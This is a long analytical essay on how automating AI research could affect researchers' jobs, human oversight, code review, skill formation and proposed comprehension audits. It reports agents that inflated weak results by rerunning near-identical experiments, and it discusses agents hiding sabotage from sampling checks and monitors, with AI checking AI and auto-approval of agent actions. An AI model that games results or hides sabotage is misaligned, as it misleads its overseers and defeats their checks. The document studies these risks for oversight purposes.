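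If AI automates 90% of research, the other 10% still takes as long as before, so the whole can be at most ten times as fast. If it automates one third, as in Narayanan's estimate for software, the whole can be at most 1.5 times as fast.

Nobody knows what share of AI researchers' time goes to engineering. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 spent most of their time on it. But a reader of Import AI guessed that the best researchers spend about 20% of their time carrying out experiments and 80% choosing them. If so, a perfect engineering agent would make those researchers at most 1.25 times as fast.

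In this model people stay closely involved, but the number needed can still change. Suppose a company's 100 researchers complete 100 projects a year, and AI then takes over 90% of the work on each project. The same people could now complete 1,000. The company still needs all 100 researchers if it wants 1,000 projects and has enough computing power for them, but it needs only 40 if it has computing power for just 400 projects.

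Amdahl's law also assumes that the remaining tasks stay the same. The reader who defended creativity preferred economists' O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others, so researchers who no longer write code could put that time to good use by choosing better experiments. Clark agreed that people would probably improve the quality of whatever AI can't yet fully automate.

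In the expanding-pie model, people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research might then go very fast while the number of researchers holds steady or grows. Of the four models, this is the closest to what happened to programmers, and it has plenty of precedent in the wider economy. According to *The Turing Trap* (2022), 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But for the number of researchers not to fall, new tasks have to appear at least as fast as AI learns to do the old ones.

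New evidence may not show which model is right. Some people see a rise in the share of automated tasks as the start of an explosion, while others will say that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and is about to run out of them. Toner and colleagues point out that AI could sideline a company's researchers before the company changes whom it hires or dismisses, so employment figures could also arrive too late to help.

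### Leontief's horses

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would become less important to production "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased".

For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways were replacing stagecoaches. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains how this could happen. A horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but canals made transport so much cheaper that people sent far more goods. The railway that opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830 cut the number of daily coaches from 29 to one within three years. But passengers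 and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

In 1900, then, horses had a record much like that of programmers today. That record ended when the internal combustion engine eventually replaced horses in nearly every kind of work, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States was 85% below its peak. The change was slow enough to mislead people. A tractor maker assured farmers in a 1915 sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and as late as 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

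Leontief's forecast about people has not held up so far. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, when he was developing the argument, and he thought it was rising from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that the rate has since fallen to 5.5% or less several times. This counts against his timing, but it doesn't show what would happen if a machine could replace people as generally as the engine replaced horses.

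Comparative advantage does not rule this out, though some economists argue that it does. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in everything. They are right about the term, since comparative advantage means being relatively better at one thing than another. But horses also had a comparative advantage, and machines still replaced them in most of their work.

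In an example from the essay on horses, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (5 tons for one mile, say), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but if the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 10 cents per ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day to the farmer, who will get rid of it if it costs $1.50 a day to keep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which helped for a while, but horses still needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

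Besides drawing a salary, a researcher who runs experiments also uses computing power. Suppose a company can run 1,000 experiments a month, and 12 of them lead to improvements if agents choose the experiments, but only 8 do if people choose. The company would lose by letting people choose, even if they worked for free. People might still be worth employing for work that needed no experiments. If their choices led to 15 improvements, the company would keep them as long as the extra three were worth more than their salaries.

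### When machines can do the new tasks too

Unlike horses, which could not learn to drive lorries, human computers could learn FORTRAN. In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo base their reply to Leontief on this sort of difference. They argue that automation keeps taking tasks from people, but the economy also keeps creating new and more complex tasks, which people do better than machines. Their account explains the growth of programming well.

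New tasks may not create work for people in AI research, because a system that can do research might learn those tasks too. Suppose a new type of model needs a new type of safety test. A company that trains one agent to design such tests can run a thousand copies of it the same day, while people are still learning to design them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) allows for this outcome, with machines taking over every task if they become cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. Otherwise, automation and new tasks can grow side by side indefinitely.

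Workers' wages could fall well before machines can do every task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which people earn a premium as long as many tasks still require them, because workers are scarce. Past a certain threshold, so few of these tasks remain that some people have to do work that machines can also do, and the premium disappears. The model covers a whole economy, so displaced AI researchers might still find well-paid work in other fields.

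Companies might also meet their growing demand for research with computers instead of people. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one AI researcher suggested, as an illustration, that $100,000 of computing power might one day do research worth $1 million in salary. At that price, a company that wanted twice as much research would buy more computing power before it hired anyone.

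Retraining takes time, and earlier workers had more of it than AI researchers may get. Human computers at Langley had over twenty years. Conversable Economist points out that farming's share of American workers fell from 25–30% to 2–3% in the 50 years before 1982. Much of that decline could happen as farmers retired and their children chose other work. By contrast, the share of Anthropic's model research that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate now to learn the parts of research that AI can't do may find that AI can do them by the time they graduate.

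### Judgement, computing power and slow institutions

People usually reply that AI is much better at work a computer can check. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, so developers can train a model by rewarding it for faster code. But it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking. In the July keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task".

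Fifteen of the 25 researchers in the interview study similarly distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A doctoral student added that even experts with decades of experience find this difficult, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, whereas the best research ideas are exceptional.

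This is a good reason to expect people to stay in AI research for some time, but perhaps not many, because a few good judges may be enough to direct a great many agents. Part of the argument is also already out of date. In July, Narayanan thought language models were nowhere near the great flashes of insight in human science, except possibly in a few narrow areas of mathematics. Since then, AI has solved much more famous mathematical problems. This fits his division between verifiable and unverifiable work, because a computer can check a proof. But finding the proof may take a lot of originality, so verifiable work can be creative too.

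Another common reply, which came up in 11 of the 25 interviews, is that computing power is limited. If agents spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, adding more agents won't speed up research much, which makes an explosion less likely. But this limit does little to preserve jobs, because people also need computing power for their experiments. Hyperdimensional makes a better case for keeping people employed. When computing power is scarce, someone has to decide which projects get it, and that involves arguments over strategy and a lot of office politics, which seem much harder to automate than coding. Those decisions need people, but usually only a few senior ones.

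Narayanan also expects organisations to change slowly. When factories first got electricity, their owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was useful, and to rearrange factories around the assembly line. Workers' training and labour laws also had to change. He thinks AI will need the same kind of reorganisation, which he says has hardly begun, even in software.

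AI companies build the tools, use new models before anyone else and know their own work well, so they can automate that work faster than most companies could. *AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a short forum post, argues that AI development could therefore be automated before other occupations. In other fields, developers need data they don't have and help from workers who may stall to protect their jobs. The post offers no evidence, but Toner and colleagues also think it conceivable that AI companies could fully automate their own research and still lack the data to automate other industries. Slow institutions might then protect the jobs of lawyers and nurses for decades while giving AI researchers hardly any protection.

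### Clark's forecast and Narayanan's

Clark wrote in May 2026 that AI R&D without human involvement, in which a leading model could train its own successor, had a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. OpenAI has a similar target, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Clark relies mostly on public test results. In September 2024, the best AI system, given the original code, could reproduce the results of about 21.5% of the hardest set of papers in a test called CORE-Bench. By December 2025, the figure was 95.5%. In METR's tests, the tasks that AI could complete half the time grew from those that would take a person about 30 seconds in 2022 to those that would take about 12 hours in 2026. AI did less well at training small models to perform better on standard tests. The best systems scored between 25% and 28%, against 51% for versions that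 people had trained.

Clark concludes from these trends that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research, because AI had not yet produced a major new idea in the field, so he puts the chance for 2027 at only 30%. If nothing has happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw that people have to fix. Evidence since May is mixed. Claude now leads far more of Anthropic's research, but the models that Epoch AI tested in October could not match a training method that people had invented.

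Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Import AI, is that a fully automated research system would have to compete with teams of people who have the same AI. The mixed team should win as long as its people help more than they slow it down. So a model might be able to train its successor years before companies stopped employing people to help.

Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but says he isn't very worried about it. He points out that a company could claim to have achieved it in two very different cases. The company might have had a language model suggest changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". Or it might have replaced the creativity of all the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who he says contribute to AI.

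He expects self-improvement in the near future to make AI faster and more efficient, because a computer can measure speed and efficiency. He does not expect it to lead automatically to humanlike AI, rapid economic change or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks each of these faces its own obstacles, many of them outside the lab. For example, a new drug often has to go through 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, no matter how clever its inventor is.

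In the keynote, Narayanan extended his argument about software engineers to other professions and compared the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He thinks AI will transform work over a couple of decades and that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He gives no probability or date for the full automation of AI research.

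Clark and Narayanan could both be right. A model might train its successor in 2028 while most teachers and lawyers go on working much as before. But Narayanan's argument is more reassuring for people outside the AI companies than for those who train models inside them. If Clark's milestone is reached, the companies may no longer need people to train models.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. Seventeen described much the same path, from assistants that speed up coding to systems that do research by themselves.

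The 25 interviewees disagreed about how easy the path would be. Most of those at the leading companies thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

Researchers also explained why the other side disagreed. People at the companies said they had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, after decades of AI falling short of what people promised. Others noted that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, which need to impress investors. These explanations could all be true, but they don't show who is right about the obstacles.

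Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they had found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and only 25 agreed to take part, so the figures can't be taken as the views of AI researchers in general. The 14 main questions did not cover when AI would be able to do research without people, or how many researchers companies would then employ.

Even so, six of the 25 raised the loss of jobs or human relevance as a risk. One, a professor, expected people to become the bottleneck once AI could run the whole research process, and thought companies would then try to remove them "by all means".

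## How much checking automated AI research needs and who could do it

As AI agents do more of the research, people could move into checking it. In his July keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan predicted that effort will move from building AI systems to evaluating them, because a computer can score much of the building work while evaluation takes judgement. Directing the work may also become a job for specialists. Rowers steer their own boat, but a modern ship with engines may need dozens of specialists to decide where it should go and how to get it there.

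### From building to evaluating

People use language models for many kinds of work, so each time the models improve, law, journalism and other fields need new evaluations. Narayanan says this evaluation work does not scale. A good test of legal research, for instance, is little help in judging how well a model checks facts for a newspaper. He also sees evaluators becoming a separate community from the people who build agents.

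Narayanan gives no figures for jobs or teams. His most concrete evidence is that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has a growing track for evaluation papers, while ICML, where he was speaking, has none. He proposed giving about half of ICML to evaluation, but he was not making a forecast and said he was "just throwing a number out there". A conference track shows what researchers write papers about, which may differ from what companies hire people to do. Narayanan leads an evaluation team that was recruiting at the time, so he knows the work well but also has an interest in its growth.

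Evaluation work can grow without creating new jobs, because the tasks within existing jobs can change. In OpenAI's published case studies of scientific software, contributors describe researchers moving from writing code to specifying it, deciding how to measure its correctness, and judging when it is ready to release.

Some evaluation is hard to automate. When Narayanan's group tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, it used judges who had spent months on the same problems but had not yet published their results. Each such test needs another unpublished paper and its authors. But AI already does some evaluation, such as judging Claude's suggested next steps at Anthropic and agents' success at OpenAI.

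Narayanan opposes automating peer review because he thinks it would give AI systems control over the direction of the field. Even if he is right that people shouldn't automate it, they may be able to, and they may do it anyway.

### Demand, capacity and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues describe an oversight gap that depends on how much oversight AI research needs (oversight demand) and how much an organisation provides. An organisation can provide less oversight than it is able to (its oversight capacity). That capacity depends on expertise and monitoring tools as well as the number of staff.

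Suppose a company's research needs 1,000 hours of checking a week. Its staff could do 800 hours but do only 600 because they have deadlines to meet, which leaves 400 hours of checking undone. Hiring more reviewers would raise capacity, but if they faced the same deadlines, much of the added capacity might also go unused.

Automation could change all three quantities in either direction:

| | How automation could narrow the gap | How automation could widen the gap |
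|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | AI makes fewer mistakes than people | Agents produce more work, make more mistakes or speed up progress so much that each decision matters more |
| Oversight an organisation can provide | Researchers have more time; agents leave detailed logs; checking tools improve | Companies employ fewer researchers; people lose their detailed knowledge of the code or can't follow the results |
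| Oversight it does provide | Checking becomes cheaper | People leave agents unsupervised or rush their decisions |

Researchers who no longer write code might use the time they save to check automated research. They might also use it to do more research, which would create more to check.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking these changes. One is the number of AI researchers at each company, broken down by team and seniority and excluding product and business staff. A fall in this number would be a warning sign. But Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so the number could hold steady or even rise until shortly before people are no longer needed.

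A second metric is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify what is on their screens, separating writing code and designing experiments from directing agents and reviewing their work. A large shift towards directing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. The metric would also show how much time people spend on oversight, but not how hard they concentrate.

The third is how much companies rely on AI for important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide computing power between teams and whether to release a model. The people who approve these decisions would say whether AI proposed the options, whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and how they oversaw the AI. They might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

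Companies could also record how many defects later turn up in AI-generated work, and compare the work people reviewed with the work they didn't. If both had equally few defects, the company could probably review less, unless people had chosen the riskiest work to review. This is the most direct measure of the gap, but Chan and colleagues think it would take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

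### A trillion tokens a day

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much text people would have to oversee. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce 864 billion tokens a day, or about 10¹².

A researcher who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours can read 600,000 words a week. A thousand such researchers could read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day, which Lermen rounds to 100 million. The agents would write about 10,000 times that much, so reading everything would take about 10 million full-time readers.

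Lermen then assumes that the number of agents grows in proportion to the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months. After four years the agents would write more than 100 times as much, and 1,000 people could read only about a millionth of it.

The speed is the least certain assumption. It comes from a 2025 report by the chip maker Nvidia of a record speed for one model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Agents that share chips with many others would probably be slower, and at 100 tokens a second they would write only 1,000 times as much as people could read. Counting each token as a word also overstates the volume a little, because English words average slightly more than one token.

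On the other hand, 250 words a minute is far too fast for checking research code, though it is a reasonable speed for reading a newspaper article. Hardly anyone could keep up that pace for 40 hours a week. If careful checking is ten times slower, that alone cancels out the correction for the agents' speed.

OpenAI's figures imply far fewer agents per person than Lermen's ten per reader. Its 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time per human workday come to nearly 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. At 1,000 tokens a second, the agents would write about 89 million tokens per person per working day. Someone who did nothing but read could get through 120,000 words a day, or about one word in 740. At 100 tokens a second, that person could read one word in 74.

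These are still overestimates, since agents spend some time waiting for programs to finish. But they suggest that OpenAI's researchers could not read everything their agents write even if they did no other work. The exact ratio in Lermen's estimate is unreliable, but the conclusion that people can't read everything holds even if the assumptions change a lot.

### How much of it needs reading

Nobody reads everything a compiler produces either, and much of what research agents write would be reasoning, abandoned drafts and logs. The head of a laboratory doesn't read every page of the staff's notebooks. The number of people needed therefore depends heavily on what share of the text somebody has to read:

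| Share of the trillion tokens that people read | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|
| All of it | About 10 million |
| 1% | About 100,000 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | About 10 |

Agents are less predictable than compilers, so it is riskier to stop reading their output. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. If it always fails on the same 30% of tasks, people can check only those, but if it might fail on any task, they have to check everything. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

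People can't rely on the agents' own summaries to decide what to read. When Owen and Bye asked whether AI can automate AI research, their answer was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Their agents had made weak results look better by rerunning nearly identical experiments.

Checkers could read less by checking a random sample. If 1% of agents' reports contain a serious error, checking 300 reports gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works about as well for 10 million reports as for 10,000, so a company could measure its agents' usual error rate without hiring more checkers as its research grew. Sampling is much worse at finding rare problems. If agents conceal sabotage in one report in a million, checking 300 reports gives about a 0.03% chance of finding any.

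To catch rare problems, companies can have cheap automated monitors read everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable monitors, and eventually to people. According to Lermen, Google DeepMind's safety plans include such a system.

OpenAI already uses a related method in its coding agent, Codex, which works in a sandbox that limits what it can affect. By default, a person has to approve actions that would reach outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent makes these decisions. According to OpenAI, sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and the second agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

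Suppose a company's agents make 20,000 requests a day and a person needs a minute to approve each one. The company would have to employ 42 people full time to approve them all. If only one request in 200 went to a person, approving those 100 requests would take one employee less than two hours a day.

The drawback is that people now depend on the second agent. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 requests are dangerous and the agent stops 18 of them. The other two are among about 19,800 approved requests, and a person who checked 300 of those at random would have about a 3% chance of finding either one. OpenAI says only that the system catches "many of" the actions people would want stopped.

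### When human review becomes the bottleneck

In June, Anthropic predicted that once Claude's code was as good as its engineers', people would stop writing code and only review it. It also predicted that human review would hold back AI development if Claude wrote code faster than people could review it. The eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 means that someone who used to spend an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code would now need eight hours a day to review that colleague's output equally carefully.

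AI-written code can also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That increase is small compared with an eightfold rise in volume.

Anthropic responded by automating part of the review. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. The checks in use at the time had missed all of these bugs, so this would have been an improvement, though most would still have got through. The test covered only bugs that caused incidents, so it doesn't show how the reviewer would do with a flawed experiment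 that runs smoothly and gives a plausible answer.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of proposed changes at the company used to receive substantive comments, and 54% do now. According to InfoQ (2026), a review by Claude Code takes about 20 minutes, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. It found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines. Each review costs $15 to $25, according to daily.dev. At $100 an hour, that would buy 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time, hardly enough to read 1,000 lines of code.

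A code reviewer can be right nearly every time it reports a bug and still miss most bugs. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI chose to prioritize avoiding false alarms over finding every problem, so that developers would keep trusting its code review tool. OpenAI's own developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments.

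By November 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every proposed change inside OpenAI, and it was part of the same Codex model that wrote code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). This is cheap, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI produces false confidence, because both can miss the same errors. Human computers had the same problem when they checked a calculation by repeating it with the same method. An AI reviewer from another company might make different mistakes, although models trained on similar data may still share many of them.

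People still have the final say in much of this work. Anthropic's reviewer can't approve changes, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review Google's AI-generated code. But according to Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, a team at OpenAI built a software product without writing any code by hand, in an estimated tenth of the usual time. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* adds that the team also skipped human code review. The engineers still designed the product and decided what it should do. This was an experiment with a test version of one product, so it doesn't show that human review is unnecessary for riskier work.

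### People, machines or nobody

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes two possible futures for checking. It could become a recognised profession with its own status and pay, or organisations could build chains of AI systems that check one another and leave people only the uncertain or most consequential cases. The paper treats neither as inevitable, but argues that organisations tend to automate a bottleneck instead of hiring more people. That fits what Anthropic and OpenAI have done with code review.

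The number of human checkers will rise if the amount of work grows faster than the share of it that people check shrinks. Lermen projects that agents' output will grow more than 100-fold in four years. With that growth, people would have at least as much checking to do as now even if they checked only a hundredth of the share they check today. But OpenAI's second agent made stops for human approval 200 times rarer in a single release. Approving an action is much simpler than judging a research result, so other kinds of checking may not shrink so quickly.

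Checking would create many human jobs only if AI reviewers kept missing things that people catch, across a large and growing amount of work. Companies would also have to be willing to pay for the checks and wait for them. The case for this is strongest in work that has no quick test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as a coming bottleneck in science, and peer review as already needing help to keep functioning.

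Rules could preserve human checking even where machines could do it well enough. Many open-source software projects, which let outsiders propose changes, have come under pressure from AI-generated contributions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that projects have responded with policies that generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and keep a person involved and accountable. Projects with such policies have more extensive review discussions, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

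Human checking may also make checking easier to automate. Catalini and colleagues argue that when experts correct AI systems, their corrections become training data for their replacements. A company could therefore hire many reviewers for a few years and then need far fewer. Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of experienced checkers if companies stop training juniors, which would give companies another reason to automate checking.

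To automate nearly all the checking safely, companies would need AI reviewers that caught rare and dangerous errors, including errors that the AI systems doing the research tend to make. They would also need good evidence that the reviewers worked. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of a company's research environment, then counting how often the company's monitors catch it. A few people could run these tests for very many agents. The tests would not show whether the system would attempt sabotage without being told to, or whether the monitors would catch methods that nobody had thought to try.

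Lermen points out that relying on AI to oversee other AI systems is circular, because building a trustworthy overseer is one of the goals of alignment research, the effort to make AI do what people intend. If that research is harder to automate than work on AI capabilities, as Lermen argues, companies may need trustworthy overseers before they know how to build them.

Companies could also leave much of the work unchecked. Catalini and colleagues model an economy in which automating a task keeps getting cheaper, but checking the result takes scarce human time. In this model, a company gains by releasing unchecked work because it keeps the profit while other people bear part of the risk. The argument is theoretical and assumes that customers and courts don't make the company pay for the harm.

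Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to software projects on GitHub and found that 61% had no recorded review. Of the changes with a recorded review, AI alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in the rest. People therefore took part in reviewing only 16% of all the changes, though some of the others may have had a human check that left no record, such as a developer reading the code before submitting it.

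In projects that received both agent-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing the two about as often (30% and 31% of changes, respectively). But about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes.

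## Whether the people who oversee AI research would control it

A company could employ thousands of people to check its agents' research without giving those people control over it. Chan and colleagues define oversight as requiring both understanding and steering. To steer the research, people have to find out about a problem in time, have the authority to stop the work, and have a reason to use that authority.

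Reviewers can prevent harm only if all four of these conditions hold. Suppose an agent's experiment has a dangerous flaw, and there is an 80% chance that each condition is met: the reviewers understand the flaw, they do so in time, they can stop the work, and they choose to. If the four are independent, the reviewers prevent the harm only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Hiring more reviewers might improve the first two figures, but it would not give a reviewer who finds the flaw the power to halt the training run.

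*Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses 769 task records from 56 people who developed a language model with the help of AI agents. It finds that the agents often proposed methods and made revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. Those decisions gave people control only if they could tell a good proposal from a bad one. The participants thought that about a third of the tasks they had completed with AI would have been infeasible without it, given the same scope and resources. For those tasks, they could not have checked the results by redoing the work by hand with the resources they had.

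### Learning with an AI assistant

Some researchers already look less closely at what their agents produce. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Selsam can still draw on experience from before agents wrote the code, but people who start now may never get comparable experience.

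In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

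The developers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. If AI had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average developer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

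How people used the assistant seems to have made a large difference. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published this breakdown after the researchers watched recordings of the sessions:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
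| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those with no AI. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

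The quiz tested whether people had learned a new tool. A reviewer also has to understand a particular piece of work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured that understanding more directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code, and the other had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The agent had summarized its work and shown them each proposed edit to accept or reject, but reviewing the edits did not give them the understanding that the other students got from writing the code.

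All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Most students still preferred the agent.

Professional developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) similarly said that with AI they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. They reported no real change in how often they found and fixed bugs.

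Both experiments used models that are now well out of date and tested people within an hour or two, so they don't show what happens to a researcher over five years. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data can't settle whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population, because companies record what people do with AI and not what they can do without it. Still, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that someone who has approved a piece of work understands it.

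### Lost practice and complacency

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered people who supervised automatic control systems in industrial plants. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, including the most difficult situations. The operators had to take over when something went wrong, but they had less practice than if they had run the plant by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators got the least practice.

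She also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. She cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that people miss more of a machine's failures when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and simple practice did not prevent it. People also tended to follow a machine's wrong advice and to overlook problems it had not flagged.

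Most of these experiments involved tasks such as monitoring aircraft systems, and reading research is more varied. But AI companies are creating the conditions in which complacency is worst, because researchers run several agents at once and most of what the agents produce is fine. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which people look at the work only when something seems wrong. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he placed Anthropic at that stage and said the company was moving towards one in which AI starts most of the agents itself.

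Some evidence suggests that accountability helps. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to the machine.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to make AI researchers accountable for understanding their work. Independent experts would question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The auditors might choose an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They would study it first and give the team only short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team would have to explain the work without using AI to answer.

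At least one person must understand each important aspect of the work, though the required depth varies. The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their decisions. They also need to be familiar with the results. They do not have to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that.

The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, partly because penalties would encourage them to bluff.

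A company would need to audit only a sample of its projects. If a share f of them would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If f is 5%, it takes 90 audits. Random audits would reveal a general loss of understanding, but they could easily miss a single team that doesn't understand a critical experiment, unless the auditors had some reason to look there.

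Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier rate for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with AI use. Very roughly, reviewers seem to be writing as many comments as before, or a few more, on three times as much code. They may be giving each line less attention, although agents' code may also contain fewer of the small faults that reviewers used to comment on.

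No company has yet tried the audits. Few auditors are qualified, and those who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. A team could also explain its work well and still miss sabotage by an agent. But the audits would test whether anybody understood the work, which is a great advantage over counting reviewers or hours of review.

### Controlling software without reading it

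People do not always need to understand the details of a system to control it. High-level languages let programmers direct larger programs without handling machine instructions. Chan and colleagues use this as an analogy for how AI could improve oversight. If agents are like compilers, researchers could gain control even as they stop reading code.

The comparison holds to some extent, because AI researchers have never fully understood the models they train, yet have usually managed to make them useful. But programmers could stop reading a compiler's output because the language defines what each statement means and the compiler translates it the same way every time. Instructions to an agent have no such defined meaning, and the agent may carry out the same instruction differently each time.

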